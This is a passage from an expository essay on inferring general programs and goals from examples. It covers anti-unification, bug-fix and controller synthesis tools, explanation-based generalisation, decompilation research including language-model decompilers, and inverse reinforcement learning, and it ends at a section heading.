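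The same preference can help programmers. *Programming with Ellipses* (2026) uses anti-unification to work out what "…" means in code. When a series starts with `f x1` and ends with `f xn`, the algorithm gives `f v`, where `v` stands for the items from `x1` to `xn`. The template `u v` would also fit, with `u` standing for a series of functions that are all `f`, but the program would then have to build an unnecessary second list.

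If the intended program is itself a template that covers all the observed behaviours, the least general generalisation can err only by being too narrow. The intended program must be at least as general, so it covers everything the least general generalisation covers. This guarantee fails if the language can't express the intended program, as with "a different room".

Anti-unification keeps every accidental regularity in the examples, whereas a preference for short programs may drop accidental regularities but may also drop real ones. Suppose the robot presses two red, round buttons, one to the left of a door and one to the right, and ignores a blue square button. Anti-unifying the descriptions of the two pressed buttons gives "red and round, on either side". The shortest rule that separates them from the ignored button has a single condition, either "red" or "round". If the robot was choosing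 by colour and the shape was an accident, "red" is correct, but "round" is equally short and omits the condition that mattered. Without the ignored button, the shortest rule would be "press anything".

The cautious choice provides little help when features that always occurred together in training no longer do. Describing the training levels of CoinRun by the position of the coin and anti-unifying the descriptions would give something like "a coin beside a tall wall at the right-hand end", which is true of every training level. A level with the coin moved doesn't match this template, so the template doesn't determine whether the agent should go to the coin or to the right-hand end.

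### A tree of patterns at Facebook

Anti-unifying all the examples at once gives a single level of generality. Getafix, a tool Facebook built to suggest bug fixes, instead learns patterns from past fixes and arranges them in a hierarchy from general to specific (Bader, Scott and colleagues, 2019).

*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) explains that the training data consists of pairs of files from before and after a fix. Getafix converts each file into a tree that represents the structure of the code, and matches the parts of the two trees to find what changed. It then groups similar changes and anti-unifies them.

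Suppose programmers made three fixes to prevent a crash when a variable is empty, or "null":

```
1.  if (dog == null) return;   before   dog.drink()
2.  if (dog == null) return;   before   dog.sleep()
3.  if (cat == null) return;   before   cat.purr()
```

Fixes 1 and 2 have the most in common. Anti-unifying them gives a pattern that adds the check before `dog.M()`, where `M` is any action. Including fix 3 turns `dog` into a variable, so the pattern adds the check before `X.M()`. Lippert (2018) points out in *Anti unification part 6* that the results form a tree. The original edits are at the bottom, and each pattern higher up is the anti-unification of those beneath it. The tree contains both patterns, so Getafix doesn't have to determine in advance whether `dog` was essential.

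When Facebook's bug detector flags a piece of code, Getafix looks for patterns whose "before" part matches it, applies the changes, and ranks the results by how likely each is to be correct. Bader and colleagues tested this on 1,268 past fixes for six kinds of bug. The top suggestion exactly matched the human-written fix in 12% to 91% of cases, depending on the kind of bug. The top five included it for 526 of the bugs, or about 41%.

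The wide range probably reflects how repetitive the fixes are for each kind of bug. Getafix also has two advantages over an observer of one agent doing one job. Its examples come from many programmers who fixed similar bugs in different places, so many of the accidental details vary, and a developer can reject a bad suggestion.

### Finding out what fills a gap

Anti-unification shows where programs differ but not why. In the corridor with the lamp, the program for the five-cell corridor contains the number 4 wherever the general program had `target`. Specialising the lamp goal to the seven-cell corridor, with the lamp in cell 2, produces the same program with the number 2. Anti-unifying the two gives

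```
if state < X: step right
if state > X: step left
otherwise: stay
```

This recovers the planner. The goal is whatever determines `X`, but the comparison gives only two values of `X`, 4 in one corridor and 2 in the other. The expression `world.lamp` fits both. The right-hand end does not, because it would be 6 in the second corridor. But `9 - world.length` also fits both, and choosing between it and `world.lamp` requires either an inductive bias or another corridor.

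Maderbacher and Bloem (2025), in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, automate this kind of reasoning for controllers. In their main example, a robot on a track must keep visiting both a loading zone at position `min` and an unloading zone at position `max`, while wind pushes it by up to one step either way. To get one controller that works for any track, their tool, Prasanva, builds controllers for a few particular tracks and generalises from them.

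On the track from 0 to 2, the part of the controller that steers the robot to the loading zone moves it left only if its position plus the wind is at least 1, to avoid overshooting. On the track from 1 to 3, the threshold is 2. Anti-unification keeps the structure the two controllers share and leaves a gap for the threshold. Prasanva then searches for an expression in `min` and `max` that equals 1 on the first track and 2 on the second, and finds `max - 1`.

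That is wrong, because on a track from 1 to 5 the robot would move left only if its position plus the wind was at least 4, and would never reach the loading zone. Both original tracks happened to be two steps long, so `max - 1` and `min + 1` were equal on each. Prasanva detects the error when it tries to prove that the controller works on every track. The failed proof provides a new track, from −4 to 0, where the correct threshold is −3. This rules out `max - 1`, which equals −1, so Prasanva switches to `min + 1`, and the proof succeeds.

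Prasanva solved 29 of the 31 benchmark problems within five minutes each, and never needed more than five particular controllers. Of two existing tools, one solved two of the problems and the other produced no controllers. Maderbacher and Bloem designed or adapted the problems themselves and call them simple, so the comparison probably favours their method. They also prove that no algorithm can solve every problem of this type.

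The correction depended on a written specification that required the robot to keep visiting both zones. The first two controllers alone were not enough to determine whether `max - 1` or `min + 1` was right. The specification is the robot's goal, so Prasanva recovers a general program for a goal that someone has already stated.

### When there is no single best generalisation

Two expressions always have a single least general generalisation if expressions count as equal only when they are identical. But programs that look different often do the same thing. Maderbacher and Bloem give the example of two conditions on whole numbers, "*x* ≥ 2 and 2 ≥ *y*" and "*y* < 4 and *x* ≥ 3". These share very little when compared position by position. Prasanva first rewrites them as "*x* ≥ 2 and *y* ≤ 2" and "*x* ≥ 3 and *y* ≤ 3", which have the obvious generalisation "*x* ≥ *p* and *y* ≤ *p*".

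One can also build laws such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* into the definition of equality instead of rewriting programs beforehand. There may then be several best generalisations. Cerna and Kutsia define a *minimal complete set of generalisations* as a set of common generalisations where no member is more general than another, and every common generalisation is at least as general as some member. They call a problem unitary if this set has one member, finitary if it has several but finitely many, infinitary if it has infinitely many, and nullary if no such set exists.

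Some anti-unification problems have more than one best generalisation, but only finitely many. In an example adapted from Cerna and Kutsia, the robot makes three button presses a day and their order doesn't matter. One day it presses red, red and blue, and the next day blue, blue and red. One best generalisation is "two of the same colour and one of any colour", and another is "one red, one blue and one of any colour". Neither is more general than the other, since green, green, red fits only the first and red, blue, green fits only the second. The observer is left with two equally specific hypotheses about what the robot was doing.

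**Infinitely many.** Multiplying anything by 0 gives 0, so the result contains no trace of the other number. Ayala-Rincón, Cerna and colleagues (2023), in *Equational Anti-Unification over Absorption Theories*, study operations with this property, called absorption. One of their simpler examples amounts to comparing 0 with (*b* × *c*) × *a*, using no law of arithmetic except absorption. There are three best generalisations:

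$$(x \times c) \times a, \qquad (b \times x) \times a, \qquad (b \times c) \times x.$$

Each becomes 0 when *x* is 0, and they differ over which factor was zero.

The set becomes infinite in a slightly larger example, where *h* is some function and the two expressions are the pairs

$$\langle 0,\; a \times h(0) \rangle \quad\text{and}\quad \langle h(0) \times a,\; 0 \rangle.$$

One generalisation is ⟨*u* × *a*, *v* × *h*(*u*)⟩. Setting *u* to 0 and *v* to *a* gives the first pair, and setting *u* to *h*(0) and *v* to 0 gives the second. In the second pair, *v* is 0, so *v* × *h*(*u*) equals 0 whatever is inside the brackets. In the first pair, the expression inside the brackets only has to equal 0. Replacing *h*(*u*) with *h*(*u* × *a*), *h*(*u* × (*u* × *a*)) and so on therefore gives infinitely many generalisations. The researchers' algorithm still stops, because it produces a finite description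 of the infinite set. They also show that the set is always finite if no variable may appear twice in a generalisation.

Absorption is relevant to recovering general programs because partial evaluation relies on it. When a program that evaluates *ax*² + *bx* + *c* becomes `x * x`, the term *bx* disappears because *b* is 0. Ayala-Rincón, Cerna and colleagues suggest that absorption can also model error handling, where a program discards most of what it was doing after an error.

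**No minimal complete set.** In some languages, one can always find a more specific generalisation. Cerna and Buran (2022), in *One or Nothing*, prove this for the simply typed lambda calculus, a language for writing functions. They consider two functions of *x* and *y*, one of which returns *f*(*x*) and the other *f*(*y*). An obvious generalisation is

$$f(Z(x, y)),$$

where *Z* stands for an unknown function. If *Z* picks its first input, this gives *f*(*x*), and if it picks its second, *f*(*y*). But the same two choices also work for

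$$f\big(Z(Z(x,y),\, Z(x,y))\big),$$

which is more specific. For example, if *k* is some other function, *f*(*k*(*x*)) is a special case of the first template but not of the second. Replacing *Z* in the same way again gives a still more specific template, and this process never ends.

If one forbids placing unknown functions inside one another, there is again a single best generalisation. *Generalization of Variadic Structures with Binders* (2025) describes a similar remedy for another language, where one can always make a template more specific by adding a condition. The remedy is to let a generalisation use only names from a finite set. Both restrictions are examples of representational bias.

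This problem arises even in simple languages. Cerna and Kutsia report that 0 and 1 have no minimal complete set of generalisations if the only laws are *x* + 0 = 0 + *x* = *x* and *x* × 1 = 1 × *x* = *x*. With just one such operation, there are always finitely many best generalisations.

*Algebraic Anti-Unification* (Antić, 2024) goes further and compares templates by the values they can take, regardless of how they are written. In two-valued logic, this makes every formula that can be either true or false an equally good generalisation of "true" and "false". That is reasonable for some purposes, but it discards the structure that made comparing programs more informative than comparing their outputs.

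Even when there are finitely many candidates, it can be hard to find the best one. Yernaux and Vanhoof (2019), in *Anti-unification in Constraint Logic Programming*, study programs made up of unordered collections of conditions. Ignoring the order is useful. If one compares "*a* and *b* and *c*" with "*a* and *c*" as trees, the result is "*a* and *X*", which misses the shared *c*. But there may then be several ways of matching up the conditions. They give the example

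$$\{f(X),\, g(Y),\, h(X,Y)\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{f(R),\, g(U),\, h(T,S)\}.$$

Matching *f* and *g* requires pairing *X* with *R* and *Y* with *U*, while matching *h* requires pairing *X* with *T* and *Y* with *S*. Each variable can be paired with only one other, so the generalisation can keep *f* and *g*, or keep *h*, but not all three.

Yernaux and Vanhoof prefer the generalisation with the most conditions, which here is the one with *f* and *g*. They prove that deciding whether a common generalisation of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They therefore propose a faster algorithm that may miss the largest generalisation. A large overlap is useful for detecting duplicated code, which is their purpose, but for someone trying to recover a goal, *h* might be the condition that mattered.

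### Generalising from one example with a known theory

Anti-unification needs at least two examples, because it treats the parts that differ between them as inessential. *Explanation-based generalisation*, which machine-learning researchers developed in the 1980s, needs only one example, but it also requires a theory of the subject and a *target concept*, a statement of what the example is an example of.

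The usual illustration is a cup. Suppose the theory consists of these rules:

```
cup(X)          if  liftable(X), stable(X), holds_liquid(X)
liftable(X)     if  light(X), has_handle(X)
liftable(X)     if  light(X), narrow(X)
stable(X)       if  flat_base(X)
holds_liquid(X) if  hollow(X), open_top(X)
```

The example is a red mug that belongs to Anna. It is light and hollow, and has a handle, a flat base and an open top. The method first uses the theory to prove that the mug is a cup. It then replaces the mug with a variable throughout the proof and collects the observable facts that the proof used:

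```
cup(X)  if  light(X), has_handle(X), flat_base(X), hollow(X), open_top(X)
```

The mug's colour and owner don't appear in the proof, so the generalisation omits them. Anti-unifying descriptions of two of Anna's red mugs would have kept both details.

Frank van Harmelen and Alan Bundy argued in *Explanation-Based Generalisation = Partial Evaluation* (1988) that explanation-based generalisation is essentially the same as partial evaluation. They compared the definitions and algorithms of the two techniques, and wrote a short Prolog program that can be interpreted as doing either.

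In the cup example, the theory can be treated as a general program that takes an object and determines whether it is a cup. A partial evaluator can specialise this program without knowing the object, by replacing each condition with its definition until only observable features remain. Since there are two rules for `liftable`, this produces two residual rules, one for cups with handles and one for narrow cups. The first is exactly the rule above. The theory already implied both rules, and Anna's mug determined which one to keep.

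The word "generalisation" is therefore a little misleading, because the new rule is more general than the mug example but narrower than the theory it came from. Like other residual programs, it is useful mainly because it is fast. Recovering a goal means going in the opposite direction, from specialised behaviour to something more general.

The result also depends on the target concept. Suppose the theory also contains rules for ornaments:

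```
ornament(X)   if  stable(X), eye_catching(X)
eye_catching(X)  if  red(X)
```

If the target is `ornament`, the same mug gives a different rule:

```
ornament(X)  if  flat_base(X), red(X)
```

Now the colour is essential, and the handle and the hollow are not. A white mug fits only the first rule, and a red brick fits only the second.

The same method applies to the robot's red button. Suppose that, in a theory of the building, any button opens the door of its room, but only red buttons silence the alarm. From the single observation `seq(goto(r1), press(red, r1))`, the target "open the door" gives `seq(goto(X), press(Y, X))`, while "silence the alarm" gives `seq(goto(X), press(red, X))`. This needs no second example with a blue button, but someone has to specify the robot's goal.

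Researchers in the 1980s also built a system that could formulate its own target concept. It derived one definition of a cup for an agent who wanted to satisfy their thirst and another for an agent who wanted an ornament. The system still needed the agent's goal as input.

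## Decompilation: recovering source code from compiled code

A *decompiler* takes a whole program in machine code, the instructions a processor runs, and tries to reconstruct the source code that a programmer wrote. Program synthesis and anti-unification start instead from a few examples of behaviour or a few related programs. Security analysts use decompilers to study malware, and hobbyists use them on old video games. Machine code determines what a program does on every input, so an analyst can get as many examples of its behaviour as they need. But many source programs compile to the same machine code, and their authors may have had different purposes.

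### One function through a compiler and back

Suppose a farm shop sells eggs in boxes of twelve, and its programmer writes this function in the language C:

```
#define EGGS_PER_BOX 12

/* Eggs needed for the week's orders */
int total_eggs(int *boxes, int days) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int d = 0; d < days; d++)
        total += EGGS_PER_BOX * boxes[d];
    return total;
}
```

A compiler could turn it into the instructions below. The labels and the explanations on the right are not in the machine code.

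```
       xor  eax, eax           ; the total is 0
       xor  ecx, ecx           ; start of the list
       test esi, esi           ; is the list empty?
       jle  done               ; if so, jump to the end
again: mov  edx, [rdi+rcx*4]   ; fetch the next number, x
       mov  r8d, edx           ; x
       add  r8d, r8d           ; 2x
       add  r8d, edx           ; 3x
       shl  r8d, 2             ; 12x
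       add  eax, r8d           ; add it to the total
       inc  ecx                ; move along the list
       cmp  ecx, esi           ; any numbers left?
       jl   again              ; if so, repeat
done:  ret                     ; return the total
```

The number 12 has disappeared. The compiler multiplies by twelve with two additions and a shift, which moves the binary digits two places to the left and so multiplies by 4. This sequence is an example from Schulte, Ruchti and colleagues, in *Evolving Byte-Equivalent Decompilation from "Big Code"*, whose tool can work out the constant behind such sequences. A good decompiler might return:

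```
int sub_401000(int *a1, int a2) {
    int v1 = 0;
    int v2 = 0;
    if (a2 > 0) {
        do {
            v1 += 12 * a1[v2];
            v2++;
        } while (v2 < a2);
    }
    return v1;
}
```

The comment and all the names are gone. The `for` loop has become a test followed by a `do` loop, because the compiler moved the check to the end of each pass to save a jump. The types have partly survived, since the instructions treat the values as signed 32-bit integers.

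Decompilers do worse at recovering more elaborate types. In *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024) show a function that fills in a record with fields named `ptr`, `end`, `added` and `flags`. The decompiled version writes to locations 0, 8, 16 and 24 bytes after an address, and returns a value, which the original didn't. They compared 235 functions with their decompiled versions and sorted the differences, apart from those in names and types, into 52 kinds. They also looked at Java, but decompiled Java was so close to its source that there was little to sort. Java's compiled format keeps many names and types that C compilers discard.

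Compilation preserves the function's behaviour on every input for which C defines a result. If the total is too large for a 32-bit number, C leaves the result undefined, but the machine code still produces some number. A decompiler can't determine whether the author intended that number or never considered the case.

A landlord's programmer could have written the same function under the name `annual_rent`, with a list of monthly rents and a constant called `MONTHS_PER_YEAR`. It would compile to the same instructions. The two functions return the same output for every input, but if the farm switches to boxes of ten, somebody has to change the 12 in `total_eggs`, while the 12 in `annual_rent` will never need changing.

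### Why decompiled code does not look like its source

Machine code has no `if` or `while`, only jumps. A decompiler divides the code into blocks that run straight through and draws an arrow wherever execution can pass from one block to another. It then looks for familiar shapes in this *control-flow graph*, such as a diamond, which usually means `if` and `else`. When no shape fits, the decompiler replaces an arrow with a `goto`, a statement that jumps to another line and makes code hard to follow.

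Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, investigated where these `goto` statements come from. Consider this code for a shop's till, modelled on one of their examples, where `puts` prints a line:

```
if (sale && member)
    puts("Extra discount");
puts("Thank you");
if (member)
    puts("Points added");
```

If `sale` and `member` are both true, the program will certainly print all three lines, so testing `member` a second time wastes an instruction. The compiler avoids this by making a copy of the "Thank you" line and jumping past the second test:

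```
if (sale && member) {
    puts("Extra discount");
    puts("Thank you");
    goto add_points;
}
puts("Thank you");
if (member) {
add_points:
    puts("Points added");
}
```

A typical decompiler returns the second version. It is a correct account of the machine code, but nobody wrote it.

Basque and colleagues used the compiler GCC to compile 1,150 functions from Coreutils, a collection of standard command-line tools. They then decompiled the functions with Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler, and traced each of the 3,002 `goto` statements in its output to something GCC had done. Turning off the optimisation in the example reduced the number to 2,121, and turning off six more reduced it to 602.

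Some of these optimisations duplicate a statement that the programmer wrote once, and others merge copies of a statement that the programmer wrote several times. A decompiler has to remove the copies in the first case and restore them in the second, so when it finds the same statement in two places, it must determine whether the programmer or the compiler repeated it. The researchers' method, SAILR, searches near `goto` statements for traces of particular GCC optimisations and reverses those optimisations.

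The decompiler DREAM, introduced in *No More Gotos* (2015), instead eliminates every `goto` by rewriting the conditions, while rev.ng does so by copying code. Basque and colleagues compared the methods on 7,355 functions from 26 Debian packages. They used their own versions of DREAM and rev.ng's algorithm because they couldn't get the originals to work. The last column gives the average number of changes needed to turn the decompiled code's control-flow graph into that of the original source code.

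| | `goto` statements | "And" and "or" in conditions | Function calls | Distance from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,367 | 6,180 | 53,995 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 3,980 | 52,558 | 22.6 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 4,279 | 52,508 | 22.5 |
| DREAM | 0 | 43,661 | 51,204 | 46.0 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 2,003 | 166,798 | 71.3 |

The methods that remove every `goto` produce code furthest from the source. Programmers do use `goto` (the Linux kernel contains 3,754), so favouring tidy code is a poor way to infer what a particular author wrote. The comparison between SAILR and Hex-Rays is less clear because the distances are estimates, which can be far too high for large functions. In one case the estimate was 306 when the true distance was at most 4.

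### Same behaviour, same machine code, same source

Decompiled code can be judged by whether it behaves like the original on every input, whether it compiles to identical machine code, or whether it matches the author's original text. With the same compiler and settings, identical source gives identical machine code, and identical machine code gives identical behaviour. Neither implication holds in reverse. A version of `total_eggs` that added up the boxes first and multiplied by 12 at the end would behave the same, but would normally compile to different instructions. `annual_rent` has different source from `total_eggs` but compiles to the same instructions.

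In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) call a decompilation "perfect" when recompiling the recovered source code gives machine code identical to the original. In their 24-hour competition, more than 150 people attempted this, with over 300 successes. Comparing the machine code is enough to prove success, whereas tests may miss some path through the program. The standard also rules out vagueness. Burk and colleagues note that source code specifies what happens when a list is empty, which the description "this function averages a list of integers" leaves open. The vague description may still be the better answer for someone who wants to know the function's purpose.

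Aiming for identical machine code seems to bring people closer to the author's source code. Basque and colleagues examined 30 participants' attempts at one of the competition's problems and found that the structure of the code became more like the original as participants submitted improved versions.

Source code that compiles to the same bytes as the original program can still differ from the original source. Schulte and colleagues search for such code automatically. They recombine pieces of human-written code from a large database, compile the results and keep those whose bytes are most similar to the target. They matched 10 of 19 small programs completely. One of these adds up the even numbers in a sequence until the total reaches a million. In the original source, the limit is a constant called `MAX` and the numbers are stored as `int`. The recovered program compiles to the same bytes,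 but it has a bare 1000000, different variable names and some numbers stored as `long int`.

### Matching the code of console games

Hobbyists apply the same standard to entire games and call this *matching decompilation*. In 2026 the programmer Chris Lewis announced in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that every function in this 1999 Nintendo 64 game now had a C version that compiled to the original instructions. The project took a little under two years. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit and run code, did much of the work, and other enthusiasts contributed.

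Knowing the compiler helps because programs with the same behaviour often compile differently. *GCC 2.8.1 Tips and Tricks*, a guide for people decompiling games, gives an example in which the variable `temp` becomes 10 if another variable is 1, 2 if it is 0, 2 or 3, and 5 otherwise. An automatic decompiler produces nested `if` and `else` statements, but the code that matches the original when compiled is a `switch`, a statement that lists the cases one by one. Both versions behave the same way, but someone with the right compiler can compile each and discard the first because its output differs from the original.

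In the planner equation *p*(*R*) = π, the compiler corresponds to the planner *p*, the source code to the reward function *R* and the machine code to the policy π. This is only an analogy, but it shows that the hobbyists are in a favourable position, because they can obtain the compiler and run it on as many guesses as they like.

Even so, code that matches can be very different from what the original programmer wrote. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis describes using a program that tried millions of small changes to the code to find a match. It added pointless loops and reused variables illogically, and some of these changes worked because they made the compiler produce the right instructions. Lewis eventually stopped using it. Some functions in the finished project still contain hand-written machine instructions whose only purpose is to force a match, and many have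 automatically generated names.

One function had only 86 instructions. Lewis knew that it calculated one divided by the square root of a number, but for months neither he nor Anthropic's model Claude could write matching source code for it.

Lewis therefore also asks that the matching code be something a programmer of the time could plausibly have written (quoted in Willison, 2025). Matching bytes can't establish this, so someone has to judge it from how people wrote games in the 1990s.

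### Lifting optimised code to a specification

Finding out what a piece of code computes doesn't require recovering the author's exact text. *Lifting* translates low-level code into a more general description that leaves out the optimisations. It comes closer to recovering a purpose than the other techniques in this section.

Suppose we have a loop that calculates the sum of each number in a list and its two neighbours. To avoid fetching the same number three times, it keeps the last two in variables:

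```
left = in[0]
mid  = in[1]
for i = 1 to n - 2:
    right  = in[i+1]
    out[i] = left + mid + right
    left   = mid
    mid    = right
```

We would like to recover the formula

$$\mathrm{out}[i] = \mathrm{in}[i-1] + \mathrm{in}[i] + \mathrm{in}[i+1] \quad \text{for } 1 \le i \le n-2.$$

*Verified Lifting of Stencil Computations* (Kamil, Cheung et al., 2016) presents a system that automates this for Fortran programs. A *stencil* is a calculation that fills each cell of a grid using a fixed pattern of nearby cells. The system alternates between proposing a formula and trying to prove it. If its only test so far is the list 1, 2, 3, 4, for which the loop gives 6 and 9, it might propose 3 × in[*i*], which fits both outputs. A checker then looks for an input on which the loop and the formula disagree, such as 0, 0, 1, where the loop gives 1 and the formula gives 0. The system adds this input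 to its tests and proposes another formula.

When the system finds no counterexample, it needs a proof that covers lists of every length. For this it must find a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. Here the invariant is that `left` equals in[*i* − 1], `mid` equals in[*i*], and every output so far obeys the formula. The invariant holds before the first pass, when there are no outputs yet. If it holds at the start of one pass, that pass writes the correct output and updates the two variables, so it also holds at the start of the next. When the loop ends, every output therefore obeys the formula. The proof assumes that writing to `out` never changes `in`, so the two lists must not overlap in memory.

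*Helium* (Mendis, Bosboom and colleagues, 2015) starts from machine code without names. To find the code for an image filter, it runs the program with and without the filter and looks for instructions that run only when the filter is on. It then records how the program calculates each output value. In one record, the program might add the values at addresses 2000, 2004 and 2008 and store the sum at 5004. In the next, it might add the values at 2004, 2008 and 2012 and store the sum at 5008. The records have the same structure, and the distance from each input address to the output address is the same in every record. By solving linear equations, Helium replaces the addresses with positions in a grid. This is much like anti-unifying the records and then looking for expressions to fill the gaps, as Prasanva does, although the two lines of work are separate.

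Mendis and colleagues used Helium to recover seven calculations from Adobe Photoshop and four from the image viewer IrfanView. They wrote the results in Halide, a language in which programmers state the formula for each pixel separately from the order in which to calculate the pixels. Halide's compiler could then optimise the formulas for newer computers. Unlike Kamil and colleagues' system, Helium doesn't prove its formulas correct, because it relies on recordings of particular runs.

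Both systems assume that the code is a stencil, which is a strong representational bias. Requiring a proof makes such a bias safer than it was in FlashFill, which could return a wrong rule if its language couldn't express the right one. Verified lifting returns nothing for a sorting program because it finds no formula it can prove.

A lifted formula describes what the code does, including its mistakes. If the programmer had accidentally stopped the loop one step early, the formula would leave out the last cell. The formula also doesn't identify the code's purpose, since a sum of three neighbours could be part of a blur filter or a running three-day total of a shop's sales.

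### Language models as decompilers

Language models can translate machine code into C directly, or they can improve the output of a conventional decompiler. In *SoK*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight such systems on 45,000 samples, which they made by compiling 500 C functions for nine types of processor at five levels of optimisation, with and without names.

*SK2Decompile* (2025) introduced a system that uses two models. The first reconstructs the code's structure with placeholder names, and the second fills in the names. Agent4Decompile has a model repeatedly repair its code in response to compiler errors and failed tests. FidelityGPT finds and corrects typical distortions in a decompiler's output. Nova, a model trained specially on machine code, works without a conventional decompiler.

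| System | Passes behaviour tests | Same machine code | Similarity to the source text (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 58% | 22% | 0.25 |
| FidelityGPT | 35% | 17% | 0.39 |
| SK2Decompile | 33% | 19% | 0.42 |
| Nova | 3% | 3% | 0.18 |

Agent4Decompile did best at matching the original program's behaviour and machine code, but its source code was much less like the author's than FidelityGPT's or SK2Decompile's. A smaller experiment by Kohli and colleagues suggests why. They let a model revise its code once after seeing the compiler's error messages. About a quarter more functions then passed the behaviour tests, but similarity to the original source fell by 3.8% because the model had added defensive code to get the functions to compile.

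The percentages may understate what language models can do, because Agent4Decompile and FidelityGPT ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open model well behind the strongest ones. But the functions came from ExeBench, a public collection that the models may have seen in training, which could have inflated the results.

Some failures were also due to missing evidence. A 64-bit program typically passes whole numbers and fractional numbers to a function in separate registers, so the function's instructions may not show which kind came first. They also don't show inputs that the function never uses. The rest of the program can supply some of this information, which ExeBench leaves out and *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) restores. With the extra information, OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol produced working code up to 26.5% more often for functions that read stored constants, and up to 21.0% more often for functions with unused inputs.

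Because of their experience with C, models can recover a program's behaviour better in C than in its original language. Kohli and colleagues translated 50 of the functions into five other languages, compiled them, and asked a model to recover them. When the original was in Fortran, 11% of the recovered programs passed the behaviour tests if the model wrote Fortran, and 29% passed if it wrote C. A C program that behaves correctly is useful to an analyst even if the original was written in another language.

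### Do plausible names recover intent?

*Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2022) describes variable names and custom types as technically impossible to recover from compiled code. Yet its model predicted the original type 75.8% of the time, because programmers tend to write similar code in similar situations. Schulte and colleagues cite a study of 430 million lines of code which found that passages of one to seven lines are seldom unique.

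Such predictions can be accurate on average without recovering what a particular author meant. The egg function compiles to the same instructions whether its source says `total_eggs` or `annual_rent`, so a decompiler given only those instructions has to treat both cases the same way. If it always suggests `annual_rent`, it will be right for the landlord's program but wrong for the farm's. A better model might learn which name is more common, but it still couldn't tell which one a particular author used.

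The rest of the program may reveal a function's purpose. If another function prints the result after the words "Rent due", that is evidence of the purpose, and a model that uses it is doing more than repeating what programmers usually write. Lewis made a discovery of this kind while documenting the part of Snowboard Kids 2 that handles cheat codes, finding a code that nobody had known about.

The function names that helped language models in the CodeARC experiments came from the programmers. A name generated by a decompiler carries no such independent information and can mislead. Suppose a function divides the sum of a list by its length plus one. A model might reasonably call it `average`, and the analyst might then overlook the added one, which could be a mistake or deliberate.

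## Inferring a reward function from a complete policy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the machine-learning version in 2000, but economists had been working on similar problems since the 1970s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of is at Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function depends on traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

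Copying a policy is easier than inferring a reward function, but a copied policy is of little use when conditions change. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so economists could not directly observe from past data how Danes would behave under a lower tax. They inferred car owners' preferences from behaviour under the high tax and used them to predict the effects of other rates.

Most methods assume that the observer knows the planner, just as the hobbyists who decompile games know the compiler. The simplest assumption is that the agent plans perfectly and so earns the highest possible total reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1.

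### Two rewards for one policy

Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor receives a reward on each step that depends only on its cell. The "lamp reward" (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) is nonzero only in cell 4. The "staircase reward" (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) increases with each cell to the right. Both make it optimal to step right in cells 0 to 3 and stay in cell 4.

If a wall is added between cells 2 and 3 and the agent starts in cell 0, an agent with the lamp reward can no longer earn anything, so it is indifferent between all its actions. An agent with the staircase reward goes to cell 2 and stays there.

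Many other rewards fit the original policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Ng and Russell that describes all of them. A policy π is optimal for the reward *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here *P*<sub>π</sub> contains the transition probabilities under the policy, and *P<sub>a</sub>* contains those for always taking action *a*. The product (*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)⁻¹*R* lists the total discounted reward from each cell if the agent follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires that no other action leads to a more valuable cell.

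In the corridor, this means that each cell's value must be at least as high as that of the cell on its left. The rewards need not increase from left to right. With γ = 0.9, the reward (0, 0, 1, 0, 5) also fits, because the 5 in cell 4 makes it worth leaving cell 2 and crossing cell 3.

### Removing ambiguity with experiments

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity arises because the same goal can be written as different rewards. Adding the same number to every cell, or multiplying every cell by the same positive number, doesn't change which policies are optimal in any environment. They remove this ambiguity by rescaling each reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The staircase reward becomes (0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1) and the lamp reward stays as it is, so the two are different goals.

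Amin and Singh also count constant rewards as a representational problem. If every cell has the same reward, every policy is optimal, so no experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent. An indifferent agent might happen to behave exactly like one that has preferences, so an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would get some others wrong. They therefore require a correct answer only for agents that are not indifferent.

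*Experimental* ambiguity remains when the chosen environment can't distinguish between two genuinely different rewards, as with the lamp and the staircase before anyone builds the wall. Observing the agent in more environments can remove this ambiguity. If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, Amin and Singh prove that a small, logarithmic number of experiments is enough.

A lottery illustrates why so few can be enough. Suppose we know that the reward is 0 in cell 0 and 1 in cell 4, and we want to find the reward in cell 2. We let the agent choose between staying in cell 2 for ever and a lottery that sends it permanently to cell 4 with probability *p* and otherwise to cell 0. It prefers the lottery if *p* is greater than the reward in cell 2. With *p* = ¼, an agent with the lamp reward takes the lottery and one with the staircase reward stays. Each choice can halve the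 range of possible values, so ten choices determine the reward to within about a thousandth.

Few experimenters have this much control. A psychologist can rearrange a mouse's maze but can't send the mouse wherever they like. Amin and Singh show that when the experimenter has a fixed set of environments, a greedy algorithm for choosing the next one gets within logarithmic factors of the best possible result.

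### What noisy behaviour reveals

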